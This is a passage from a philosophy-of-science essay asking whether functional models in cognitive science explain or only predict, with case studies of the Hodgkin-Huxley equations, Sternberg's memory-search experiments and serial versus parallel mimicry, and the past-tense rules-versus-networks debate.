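A forgetting curve does not meet the requirement, because its variables, the time since an event and the share of correct answers, are neither parts of the memory mechanism nor properties of those parts. An equation relating the amount of calcium in the receiving cell to the number of AMPA receptors could meet it. ALCOVE would meet it only if its attention weights corresponded to something in the brain that affects categorisation as the equations describe.

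According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, which Craver co-wrote, 3M requires a model to convey some information about the underlying mechanism. The model can leave out or idealise many details, and adding more does not always improve it. Critics have often understood 3M as a demand for as much detail as possible, a reading the entry rejects. The requirement applies only to explanations of how something works on the inside. One can still explain why a balloon expanded by saying that somebody heated it.

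Wilson and Golonka hold that every term in a mechanistic model should represent a real part or process, which is a much stricter standard than including some relevant details. The original wording of 3M covers "the variables in the model" without exception, so readers can easily take it to set the stricter standard.

### Filling gaps and testing hypotheses

A mechanistic model can fall short because it has gaps or because nobody knows whether it is true. The remedies are different.

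A mechanism sketch is an incomplete description, with gaps or placeholder terms where relevant parts or operations should be. Craver's examples of such terms include "encode", "process" and "represent". They are harmless as long as everyone remembers they are placeholders, but they can give the impression that someone has explained a step when nobody has. A box labelled "encoding" in a memory diagram can give this impression. Even Povich's account of long-term potentiation has such a gap, since it describes everything between the calcium and the new receptors only as a "long biochemical cascade".

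A mechanism schema also omits details, but only those that do not matter to the type of mechanism it describes. "DNA → RNA → protein" omits the sequence of bases because it is meant to cover every sequence. Turning a sketch into a schema requires finding the missing parts and operations and adding them, which changes the model.

A how-possibly model describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon. A how-actually model describes the mechanism that the evidence shows does produce it. Povich emphasises that a how-possibly model can become a how-actually model without any change to its content, as researchers test it and the evidence for it grows. A model can therefore be complete and still be wrong about people. Craver mentions that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply. One could describe every part of such a slide rule, but most people don't multiply that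 way. The account of long-term potentiation, by contrast, is in the textbooks despite having a gap.

Wilson and Golonka conflate these two shortcomings in *Cognitive Models Are Not Mechanistic Models* (2016). They treat functional models as how-possibly models, and argue that refining them will never lead to the how-actually model because many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. But they also object that "working memory" still refers to a capacity and not a component, which is a different problem that testing the model as it stands would not solve.

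ALCOVE has good experimental support but specifies no physical parts, whereas an ordinary how-possibly model proposes parts without the evidence for them. To turn ALCOVE into a how-possibly model of the mechanism, someone would first have to propose what its nodes and weights are in the brain. Neuroscientists could then test the model by looking for those parts.

### Narrow and broad notions of mechanism

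People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about which models are mechanistic, partly because some use the word "mechanism" more broadly than others. Povich counts as a mechanism any collection of entities whose organised activity gives rise to the behaviour of the whole, even if the entities have no clear boundaries or locations. The philosopher Michael Silberstein objects that this makes the idea nearly empty. He thinks mechanistic explanation is distinctive because it breaks a system into parts and locates them, which is often hard to do with brain networks. The broad notion still excludes some things, such as aggregates, mere correlations and mathematical proofs. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science grants that little is left of the original ideal beyond looking back to the causes of things and inward to "the organized capacities of their component parts". This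 wording is close to Cummins's account of functional analysis.

Another reason concerns what a model must do to explain mechanistically. Hochstein (2015) distinguishes two answers in *One mechanism, many models*. On the "representation-as" account, the model must represent the system as a set of parts whose organised operations produce the phenomenon, in enough detail to show how someone could intervene. The table of long-term potentiation does this, apart from the reactions it skips. On the "representation-of" account, the model only has to provide important information about a real mechanism, in any form. A graph of how a connection's strength changed during the hour after stimulation would qualify, because any correct account of the mechanism has to fit that timing.

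Hochstein proposes that a mechanistic explanation is usually spread over many models, each of which contributes something the others leave out. He thinks neither of two accounts of mechanistic explanation matches what neuroscientists do. The first requires a single model to represent all the relevant parts and operations in sufficient detail, which would leave neuroscience with almost no mechanistic explanations. The second requires only that a model give some useful information about a mechanism, and almost every model in neuroscience does that.

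On the representation-as account, the working memory model does not give a mechanistic explanation, because it does not identify the parts that store speech or images. On the representation-of account, it can give a partial one, because keeping digits in mind and keeping pictures in mind depend on partly different parts if the model is correct.

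## Why predicting a phenomenon does not explain it

The case against functional models starts from the difference between predicting something and explaining it. The full argument has four premises:

1. A model can reproduce or predict a phenomenon without explaining it.
2. Many different internal organisations could produce the same behaviour.
3. Researchers choose between functional models mainly by how well the models fit behaviour.
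4. Only evidence about real parts can show which organisation is at work in people.

Therefore, functional models do not explain mental capacities on their own.

The working memory model, for example, fits the finding that people can still reason while they hold digits in mind. A critic would argue that this fit does not explain the finding, because a differently organised system could also have produced it, and that further experiments on behaviour would not show which system people have.

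Critics draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from the argument. Wilson and Golonka drew the strong one in their 2016 blog posts, that functional models do not explain at all. In *Cognitive Models Are Not Mechanistic Models*, they call functional modelling the rule in cognitive science and think it only feels as if it is heading towards a mechanism. Golonka and Wilson (2019) drew the weaker conclusion in *Ecological Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, where they count functional models as a type of explanation, but one with fewer uses. They think only a mechanistic model can both explain how coordinated behaviour arises when simpler mechanisms are linked and show what happens when the relations between several mechanisms change.

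Craver and Piccinini draw the weak conclusion that a functional model explains to the extent that it describes a mechanism. In *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, Stinson (2013) criticises this proposal, which she describes as treating cognitive models as "elliptical" mechanistic explanations, ones with pieces left out. Craver also holds that a functional model always lets us answer fewer what-if questions than the same model with mechanistic details added, but he denies that this rules out explanations at higher levels.

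The four premises don't establish the strong conclusion. Suppose people's memory is organised as the working memory model describes. Given the premises, psychologists could not be sure of this from behaviour alone, but the model might still explain what people do. The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that even a true account of a system's functional organisation explains nothing.

### Ptolemy's circles and Balmer's formula

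A model can predict a phenomenon without explaining it. In the second century, Ptolemy predicted where the planets would appear in the night sky by supposing that each one moves around a small circle whose centre moves around a larger circle. His predictions were useful, but the circles are not why the planets move as they do.

Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen emits:

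λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

The wavelength λ is in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and n is a whole number greater than 2. When n is 3, the formula gives 6,562, a red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and when n is 4, it gives 4,861, a blue-green one. Ptolemy's circles were a false account of hidden machinery, whereas this formula contains nothing about hydrogen atoms, so it gives no reason why the lines are where they are. Craver points out that it also has no variable that anyone could manipulate, since n only picks out a line.

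These examples show that a model can predict well without explaining. But functional models are quite different from Balmer's formula, because they include claims about what happens inside a person. A model from nerve physiology is a closer comparison.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

*A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952) presents a mathematical model of the action potential, or nerve impulse. When a nerve cell is at rest, few ions cross its membrane. During an action potential, the membrane first lets sodium ions in, which raises the voltage, and then lets potassium ions out, which lowers it again. The voltage in turn affects how easily ions cross the membrane.

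Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with a device called a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and measures the current it takes to do so. They used the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide. By comparing axons in sea water with axons in water that contained choline instead of sodium, they could separate the sodium current from the potassium current. Their equation for the total current is:

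I = C × dV/dt + gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + gₗ(V − Vₗ)

Here I is the current through a patch of membrane, and V is how far the voltage is from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor with capacitance C. The other terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions cross) multiplied by a driving force (how far the voltage is from the value at which that ion has no net flow). The constants gₖ and gₙₐ are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, and n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of these available at a given moment.

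The variable n lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to the equation dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn, where αₙ and βₙ are rates that depend only on the voltage. To give n a physical meaning, Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium may be able to cross the membrane only where four similar particles are all in the right position. If n is the chance that any one is in position, then n⁴ is the chance that all four are. In one axon n was about 0.32 at rest, so only about 1 per cent of the maximum potassium conductance was available. When they shifted the voltage by 100 millivolts, n rose to about 0.95, and the available share rose to about 82 per cent.

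Hodgkin and Huxley gave m³h a similar interpretation. Sodium would cross where three activating particles are in position (m³) and a blocking particle is not in the way (h). When the voltage changes, m rises quickly and h falls more slowly, so the sodium conductance rises and then falls even if the voltage stays at its new level.

### Fitting the curves

Hodgkin and Huxley chose these powers because they had seen that potassium conductance rises only after a delay but starts to fall at once. They had not found any particles. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* describes how several particles would account for this difference. Ions could not cross until the last particle had arrived, but a single particle moving away would stop them.

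A fourth power gave roughly the right delay in Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium equation. A fifth or sixth would have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. For sodium, they could have used one variable with a more complicated equation, but they chose two with simple equations because these were easier to apply to their results. They then measured the rates at many voltages, plotted them, and looked for simple formulas that matched the points.

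Hodgkin and Huxley had already learned from an earlier hypothesis that a good fit can be misleading. They had supposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule picks up sodium ions and takes them across the membrane. From this they calculated how the sodium current should vary with voltage just after a sudden change, and the result agreed reasonably well with the measurements. But the movement of the carriers should also have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and no such current appeared, so they gave up that version of the carrier hypothesis.

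### Predicting the speed of a nerve impulse

All the constants in the equations came from voltage clamp experiments, in which the axon produces no normal impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations to calculate what an axon would do without the clamp, and made no adjustments to improve the match with real axons.

Hodgkin and Huxley calculated how fast an impulse travels. They had to guess a speed and work out the voltage step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, and they tried another speed until the voltage returned to its resting value. Using the width, internal resistance and membrane capacity of a particular axon, they arrived at 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the 21.2 metres per second measured in that axon.

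The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and the right period afterwards during which the axon will not fire again. But the calculated peaks were too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley attributed partly to their simplifying use of a fourth power. The calculated exchange of potassium ions was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for that.

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations predicted the nerve impulse, which is a much more impressive achievement than fitting a curve to data and then reading the same data back off it. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the agreement did not show the equations to be "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well, so the success of theirs was no evidence for the particles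 they had in mind.

In the next paragraph, however, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that fairly simple changes in permeability, of the kind they had measured, were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fit. Craver relies on the first statement and his critics emphasise the second. The two statements are compatible because Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had explained the impulse by changes in permeability, but did not think they had explained those changes.

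### What later research found in the membrane

According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, none of Hodgkin and Huxley's papers on this work mentions ion channels. Researchers spent the following decades finding out what lets ions through the membrane, and some of the 1952 guesses proved more accurate than others.

Levy points out in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that the potassium channel has four subunits, all of which change shape as it opens. This fits the fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation surprisingly well. But the channel is a water-filled pore that twists open when the voltage changes, and its subunits are not particles that cross the membrane. The idea of a blocking particle was also partly right, and Craver describes a ball on the end of a protein chain that plugs the sodium channel.

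Hodgkin and Huxley also reasoned that any charged component moving within the membrane should produce a small current. They could not detect one, and concluded that any such current could hardly exceed a few per cent of the largest sodium current. Researchers later detected this movement of charge, and models of how a channel senses voltage now have to account for it.

Craver calls the match between Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and the channels imperfect and "merely fortuitous". That seems a little harsh as a description of the blocking particle and the moving charge, which they had reasons to propose, but it is fair for the match between the exponent of four and the channel's four subunits. They could have chosen a fifth or sixth power to improve the fit, and anyone who then inferred the number of subunits from the exponent would have been wrong.

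### Craver's practical defence

Craver concludes that the equations alone do not explain the action potential. He grants that Hodgkin and Huxley knew things they did not put into the equations, including that ions carry the current and that changes in permeability produce the impulse. He accepts that this background knowledge, which is a mechanism sketch, partly explains the impulse. But the formulas for n, m and h only describe how permeability changes. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that a table of measured values could have served the same purpose.

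In a later article, *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver calls the model an apparent "dream case" of explanation by laws, because it includes laws of physics and chemistry and one can deduce features of the nerve impulse from it. If Hodgkin and Huxley were right that the model fell short of an explanation, it is a counterexample to the covering-law account, like the barometer and the flagpole.

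Historical examples cannot settle whether scientists ought to distinguish prediction from explanation, since someone could insist that Ptolemy did explain the motion of the planets. Craver therefore gives a practical reason for the distinction. A person who knows how a system works can predict its behavior in a wider range of conditions, including when its parts change or break, and has more ways to control it.

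He supports this with experiments by Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the bottom of the tube, only three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, but the chimpanzees went on using the far end. They seem to have learned a rule that worked without understanding why. The experiment illustrates the value of knowing how a device works, but it does not show that an explanation has to go down to the smallest parts, since the chimpanzees only needed to know that things fall through holes.

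The Hodgkin-Huxley equations can be used to answer some what-if questions. For instance, they imply that an axon four times as wide, with the same kind of membrane, will carry an impulse twice as fast. They also imply that there will be no impulse if the sodium conductance is zero. But one has to know about the channels, not just the equations, to work out that a poison that blocks a pore would have this effect, or that cutting a protein chain would stop the sodium channel from closing in the usual way.

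The practical test therefore makes explanation a matter of degree. Craver's own example is Snell's law, which describes how much a beam of light bends as it passes from water into glass. Someone can use the law to control the beam by changing the angle at which the light arrives, but it does not show why light bends at all, so whether it explains anything depends on what one wants explained.

### Whether the model already explained something

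*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) responds to James Woodward and Michael Rescorla, who object that mechanists have to deny the explanatory value of ordinary scientific laws, such as the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Siegel and Craver reply that the gas law can help explain why a heated balloon popped, because heating the gas was a cause. The same law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that fact more precisely. In their view, a phenomenal model fails when someone offers it as an account of the inner workings behind the pattern it describes.

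Levy argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley model does describe the cell's inner workings. He agrees that it does not explain how a molecule in the membrane lets ions through when the voltage changes, but he thinks it does explain how events at a great many such molecules add up to an impulse in the whole cell. He thinks this explanation requires only that the membrane contains many separate gates, that each is either open or closed, and that each opens or closes at random with a probability that depends on the voltage. With enough gates, the random steps average out into a smooth current. On this reading, the model's explanation is not incomplete for omitting the structure of the gates, because that structure does not matter to how their effects add up.

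Later evidence supports this picture of the membrane. In 1980 Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels. The current through each channel jumped up and down in random steps, but several hundred recordings added together looked like the smooth current through a whole cell. Levy points out that such recordings did not depend on knowing how the channels are built.

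It is less clear how far Hodgkin and Huxley themselves held this view. Levy admits that they never set it out explicitly, but he notes that they had evidence against carriers. They also found that temperature strongly affects how fast the sodium conductance rises but has little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if a fixed number of gates open faster in the warmth. And they wrote that many sodium ions probably cross at each "active patch" of the membrane, and that such patches must be fairly sparse. So they had at least the outline of the idea, though not the proof. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also defends the model as both causal and explanatory, and argues that Craver has misread what Hodgkin and Huxley said about it.

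Each side is partly right, as Mauk's remark about the table of values helps to show. If a table had replaced the formulas for n, m and h, the model would have predicted the same impulse, so those formulas explained little. But the rest of the model would have stayed, including the separate sodium and potassium currents, the forces that drive them and the effect of voltage on both. It would still have been true that the voltage rises because sodium enters and falls because potassium leaves, which explains the impulse but not the changes in permeability.

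Functional models can explain in the same partial way if they are true. The working memory model, if true, would help explain why holding eight digits in mind slows reasoning without making it impossible. It would not explain why people can hold only about eight digits. So the first premise counts only against functional models that merely redescribe what people do. But Hodgkin and Huxley also had physical evidence for how they divided the current, because they could remove sodium from the water and measure what changed. Psychologists who divide memory into components usually have to infer the division from what people can and cannot do.

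## Why behaviour alone does not settle which functional model is right

Critics of functional models also claim that very different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour. If so, a model chosen because it fits behaviour well may still be wrong about the internal organisation, and critics add that only evidence about real parts can remove this risk. Two long-running disputes in psychology, over how people check a memorised list and how they form the past tense of verbs, test these claims.

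### Sternberg's memory-search experiments

Suppose someone memorises the digits 3, 8 and 5, then sees an 8 and has to say whether it was on the list. She will almost always be right, so we can learn little from her errors about how she does it. The psychologist Saul Sternberg instead measured how long people took to answer.

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) reports two experiments. In the first, eight students saw lists of one to six digits, one digit at a time. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if the digit had been on the list and another if it had not. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials.

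The average response time rose almost linearly with the length of the list. It was about 397 milliseconds plus 37.9 milliseconds for each digit, or roughly 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. In the second experiment, six other students kept the same list in mind for a long series of trials, and the slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit. Corbin and Marquer (2023), in *Effect of a Simple Experimental Control*, cite a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds from Sternberg's 1975 review.

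Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. At 38 milliseconds per comparison, people get through more than 25 digits a second, about four times as fast as they can silently name digits, so they cannot just be reciting the list to themselves.

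Response times rose with list length at nearly the same rate for "yes" and "no" answers. If a participant stopped as soon as she found a match, as one would expect, the rate for "yes" answers would be half the rate for "no" answers. She would need (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average to find a digit on a list of n, or 3.5 for a list of six, but all six to be sure that a digit was absent. The rates differed by 9.6 milliseconds per digit in the first experiment, but mostly because "yes" answers were unusually fast when the list had only one digit. For lists of two to six digits the difference was 3.1 milliseconds, which is within the margin of error.

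Sternberg inferred that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after a match. He pointed out that an exhaustive search, though seemingly wasteful, could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan. His functional model is unusually exact. It specifies the number of steps and how long each takes, but not where in the brain they happen. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro later used the model as a test case in the dispute over mechanism sketches.

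Sternberg also considered whether people might make all the comparisons at once, which psychologists call parallel processing. If the comparisons all started and finished together, a longer list would take no more time. If each took a random amount of time and the person waited for the slowest, a longer list would take more time because it would be more likely to include a slow comparison. But if the comparison times are independent, there is a limit to how fast the total time can increase with list length, and the students' times rose faster than that. Sternberg had therefore ruled out one large family of parallel models, but not models in which the comparisons compete with each other.

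### A parallel model with the same response times

James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, was among those who showed in the following years that such a model can produce Sternberg's straight line. Suppose a person compares the test digit with all n memorised digits at once, but completes comparisons at a fixed total rate, v, which she divides equally among the digits she is still comparing. The duration of each comparison follows an exponential distribution, so at a given rate, an unfinished comparison has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond however long it has already run.

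While n comparisons are under way, each finishes at rate v/n. Together they produce completions at rate n × v/n = v, so the first completion takes 1/v on average. The remaining n − 1 comparisons then each finish at the higher rate v/(n − 1), so the next completion also takes 1/v on average. The same is true at every step, so the whole list takes n/v on average.

Let 1/v be 38 milliseconds. With three digits, each comparison would take 114 milliseconds on average if it stayed at a third of the total rate. But the first of the three to finish takes only 38 milliseconds on average, and the other two then speed up. The whole search takes an average of 3 × 38 = 114 milliseconds, the same as three comparisons made one after another at 38 milliseconds each.

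The table gives the average search time in milliseconds for this model, for a serial model with exponential comparison times, and for a parallel model of the kind Sternberg excluded. In that parallel model, each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, however many others are under way, and a search of n items takes an average of 38 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) milliseconds.

| Digits on the list (n) | Serial | Parallel, fixed total rate | Parallel, independent comparisons |
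|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 3 | 114 | 114 | 70 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 5 | 190 | 190 | 87 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

The serial model and the fixed-rate model give the same distribution of search times, not just the same average. In both, the search time is the sum of n independent exponential times, each with a mean of 38 milliseconds. Sternberg therefore could not have told the models apart by testing more students. If the person finishes every comparison before answering, the "yes" and "no" slopes are also equal in both models.

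Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more hypotheses equally well. The serial and parallel models strongly support the critics' claim about different organisations, because they disagree about something quite basic. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, stresses that a parallel machine made of "wires, gears or neurons" works differently from a serial one even when the same mathematics describes their response times. If both processes were interrupted, the serial one would leave at most one item partly processed, while the parallel one could leave several.

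Townsend concluded that a rising straight line mainly shows that the process slows down as it gets more to do. Psychologists call this "limited capacity", where capacity is the amount of work a process can handle at once. Many of them still treated a straight line as evidence of serial processing. Some defended this by saying that the serial model is simpler, but Townsend doubted that it always is. For example, with practice, people's times on some search tasks hardly increase with the number of items. It is arguably simpler to suppose that a parallel process has become less limited than that a serial process has become parallel. He also warned that researchers who agree to call a process serial for convenience soon come to believe that it is.

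### Better experiments on behaviour

Townsend proposed different experiments on behaviour. In one design, people see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. If processing is serial, people have only about 40 milliseconds for each item when the items appear together, so they should make more mistakes than when they appear one at a time. If processing is parallel, they have the full 200 milliseconds for every item either way. Experiments of this kind around 1970 supported parallel processing of brief visual displays.

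Townsend also developed a factorial method, partly with Georgie Nozawa, that varies two factors at once. Each factor has to speed up or slow down one part of the process without affecting the other. With two words on the memorised list, for example, an experimenter can make either of them sound like the test word, which slows the comparison between that word and the test word. This gives four conditions: both comparisons fast, only the first slow, only the second slow, and both slow.

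Suppose a fast comparison always takes 40 milliseconds and a slow one always takes 60. The search times would be as follows.

| First comparison | Second comparison | Serial | Parallel, waiting for both | Parallel, stopping at the first to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Fast | Slow | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Slow | Fast | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Slow | Slow | 120 | 60 | 60 |

In the serial search, slowing the second comparison adds 20 milliseconds whether or not the first is slow. In the parallel search that waits for both comparisons, it adds 20 milliseconds if the first is fast but nothing if the first is slow, because the person is waiting for the first anyway. In the parallel search that stops as soon as either comparison finishes, it adds time only if the first is slow too. Real comparison times vary, but Townsend and his colleagues proved that the direction of these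 differences stays the same as long as the two times are independent. Since the list always has two items, the experimenter doesn't have to interpret an increase in response time with list length.

In 1995 Townsend and Nozawa extended the method from averages to whole distributions. For each moment after the test item appears, the experimenter calculates the share of trials still unanswered in each of the four conditions, and compares the four shares in the same way as the averages. Plotted over time, the result is a curve that dips below zero and then rises above it by an equal area if the search goes through both items serially, but stays below zero if the search is parallel and waits for both items.

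Townsend and a colleague later applied this version to Sternberg's task. Five people each completed about 5,000 trials with lists of two invented words, and the analysis used the trials in which the test word was not on the list. One person's results had the serial pattern throughout, and another's had the parallel pattern. The other three had the serial pattern when the test word followed the list after 0.7 seconds, and the parallel pattern when it followed after two seconds, the delay in Sternberg's first experiment. If the researchers had averaged the five people's results, they would have concluded that everyone searched serially.

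These results are more convincing where they indicate parallel search. The findings of serial search depend partly on the absence of a significant difference, and the experiment had a low chance of detecting a small one. They also depend on the assumption that slowing one comparison does not affect the other. This assumption fails for the parallel model that mimicked Sternberg's results, because a slower comparison takes up effort for longer and so delays the other. If one comparison needs 40 milliseconds of a person's full effort and the other needs 60, she takes 100 milliseconds on average for both, whether she does them in turn or shares her effort between them. The factorial method can therefore rule out many parallel models, but additive averages do not rule out this one.

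Research on reading and vision has had similarly mixed results. White (2026) tested whether people benefit when two words on a screen, rather than one, fit what they are looking for. On the standard serial model they should not, because they only have to process one of the words. When the task was to detect a colour, people did benefit, which counts against that model. When they had to judge the words' meaning, a second target made them worse, which fits either the standard serial model or some parallel models with limited capacity. Results also conflict for visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. The Psychonomic Society's *"Popout" and the Airbus A380* reports that Moran and colleagues found a serial model better than a parallel one in every case they tried. But other researchers simulated 29 visual search studies and concluded that most of the searches were parallel.

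Sternberg defended his account in a later review of the evidence, arguing that some of his critics' claims ignored changes in procedure that produce similar-looking but measurably different response times. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment, though they also describe designs that have succeeded.

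So behaviour, and not only evidence about parts, can sometimes decide between functional models. The kind of behaviour Sternberg recorded could not separate the serial model from its parallel rival, but other behaviour has separated many such models. This requires an experiment for which the rival models predict different results, and someone has to work out mathematically that they do.

### A network that learned the past tense

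Most English verbs form the past tense regularly, as in "walk" and "walked". Around 180 do not, and many of these are among the most common, such as "go" and "went". Young children often use an irregular form correctly for a while and then start to say things like "goed" as well. They can also add the regular ending to verbs they have never heard. For a long time, most linguists and psychologists took this as good evidence that children learn a rule.

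In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that behaved similarly without containing any such rule. It had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds. "Came", for instance, consists of the triples start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end. Every input unit was connected to every output unit.

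To train the network, Rumelhart and McClelland gave it a verb's stem and compared its output with the correct past tense. They strengthened the connections from active input units to any output unit that was wrongly off, and weakened those to any that was wrongly on. Because similar-sounding verbs activate many of the same units, training on "sing" also affected the output for "ring".

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network to form the past tense of ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and went through the list ten times. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs, began to make errors like "comed" soon after the new ones were added, and then gradually recovered. By the end it made very few mistakes on the 420 verbs. They also tested it on 86 verbs that were not in its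 training, and it produced the right past tense for about two thirds of the regular ones.

Two very different functional models of the same capacity both seemed to account for the errors that had been the best-known evidence for rules.

In a long reply published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the network started to make errors like "comed" because the share of regular verbs in its training had jumped from 20 to 80 per cent, and that a child's vocabulary doesn't change that abruptly. They also pointed to mistakes that no English speaker would make, such as giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and no answer for "jump". The network couldn't give different past tenses to verbs that sound alike, although people say that someone rang a bell, wrung out a cloth and ringed a city with soldiers. And it could learn patterns that no known language uses, such as reversing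 the order of a word's sounds, as easily as it learned English.

Pinker and Prince favoured a model with two components, which Pinker later called "words and rules". In this model, people store irregular forms in a memory that links similar words, somewhat as the network does. A rule adds the regular ending whenever this memory does not supply a past tense. A child who says "goed" has failed to retrieve "went" and has applied the rule instead. In 1992, Gary Marcus, Pinker and several colleagues counted such errors in transcripts of 83 children and found that the typical child made them only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

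These objections were mostly about behaviour, and they showed that the 1986 network was not a good model of English speakers, but not that people have a rule. Other researchers avoided many of the original mistakes by building networks that represented sounds better, or by training networks on a vocabulary that grew gradually.

Evidence from brain damage did not end the argument either. In 1997 Michael Ullman and his colleagues reported that people with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular verbs, while people with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular and invented ones. One would expect this if memory and rule are separate components that depend on different parts of the brain. Two years later Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg trained a single network on the sounds and meanings of verbs and then damaged parts of it. Damage to the units for meaning affected irregular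 verbs most, while damage to the units for sound affected invented verbs most. A system without rules could therefore produce a pattern that looked like the loss of a rule.

Rule-based models changed too. In 2003 Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes asked people to rate past tenses of invented verbs and found that ratings of regular forms also depend on how the verb sounds, which is hard to explain with a single rule that applies to all verbs alike. Their own model has many rules, each scored by how reliably it works for verbs of a certain kind. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network gives nearly all unfamiliar regular verbs the right ending, which answers several of Pinker and Prince's objections. But in 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting points and found that its agreement with people's choices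 for invented verbs varied from run to run. Even the combined runs matched people less well than Albright and Hayes's older rules.

The same question now comes up about language models, which researchers train on far more text. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied how one of them turns invented adjectives into nouns, as English speakers turn "available" into "availability" and "selfish" into "selfishness". They compared its choices with those of a rule-based model and of a model that works by similarity to stored examples. The two fitted equally well where English is regular, but the similarity model fitted much better where English varies. This is evidence about a computer program, and people may do something else, but it suggests using variable forms to test rules against similarity, because both approaches get regular verbs right.

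Behavioural evidence has been quite good at ruling out particular models of the past tense, but much less good at deciding between rule-based and network approaches, because the supporters of each could build a better version after every failure. Townsend's proofs cover whole classes of serial and parallel models, but nobody has given a comparable proof for rules and networks in general.

### Whether mechanistic hypotheses have the same problem

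Different hypotheses about physical parts can also fit the same data equally well. Hodgkin and Huxley's hypothesis that carrier molecules take sodium across the membrane was about parts, and it agreed with their measurements for a while. A more systematic example comes from the small group of nerve cells that drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's or lobster's stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the strengths of the connections and the mixture of ion channels. Many versions that differed widely in these respects produced almost the same rhythm, so we cannot tell from the rhythm alone which of them an animal has.

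Recording from the parts does not always help decide between models. When a monkey decides which way a pattern of dots is moving, the average activity of certain cells in its parietal cortex rises gradually. Like Sternberg's straight line, this average is compatible with two quite different processes. Each cell might build up evidence little by little, which had seemed the natural conclusion, or it might jump suddenly from one level to another at a different moment on each trial, so that averaging turns the jumps into a smooth slope. Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued in 2015 that many of the cells jump, but other neuroscientists disputed their analysis.

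Underdetermination is therefore not unique to functional models, but researchers can collect more kinds of evidence to test mechanistic ones. To decide between two hypotheses about the stomach circuit, they can measure the strength of a connection, or block a channel and see what happens to the rhythm. A researcher with two purely functional models of memory search can only look for another task on which their predictions differ. Townsend found one, but for some pairs of models this may take a long time. To use evidence from the brain, she would first have to add a hypothesis about what in the brain carries out the comparisons. She could then check whether activity related to the memorised digits occurs one digit at a time or for all of them at once. She would have to check this on single trials, because a serial search that takes the digits in a different order each time would look parallel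 when averaged across trials.

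## Are functional models unfinished mechanistic models?

Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses (their name for functional models) are mechanism sketches, which become full mechanistic explanations once someone adds the missing structures. On this view, a hypothesis about what in the brain carries out a function, such as making the comparisons in memory search, supplies something the functional model was missing all along. In the blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded from this that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms, so psychological explanation is neither distinct from neuroscientific explanation nor independent of it.

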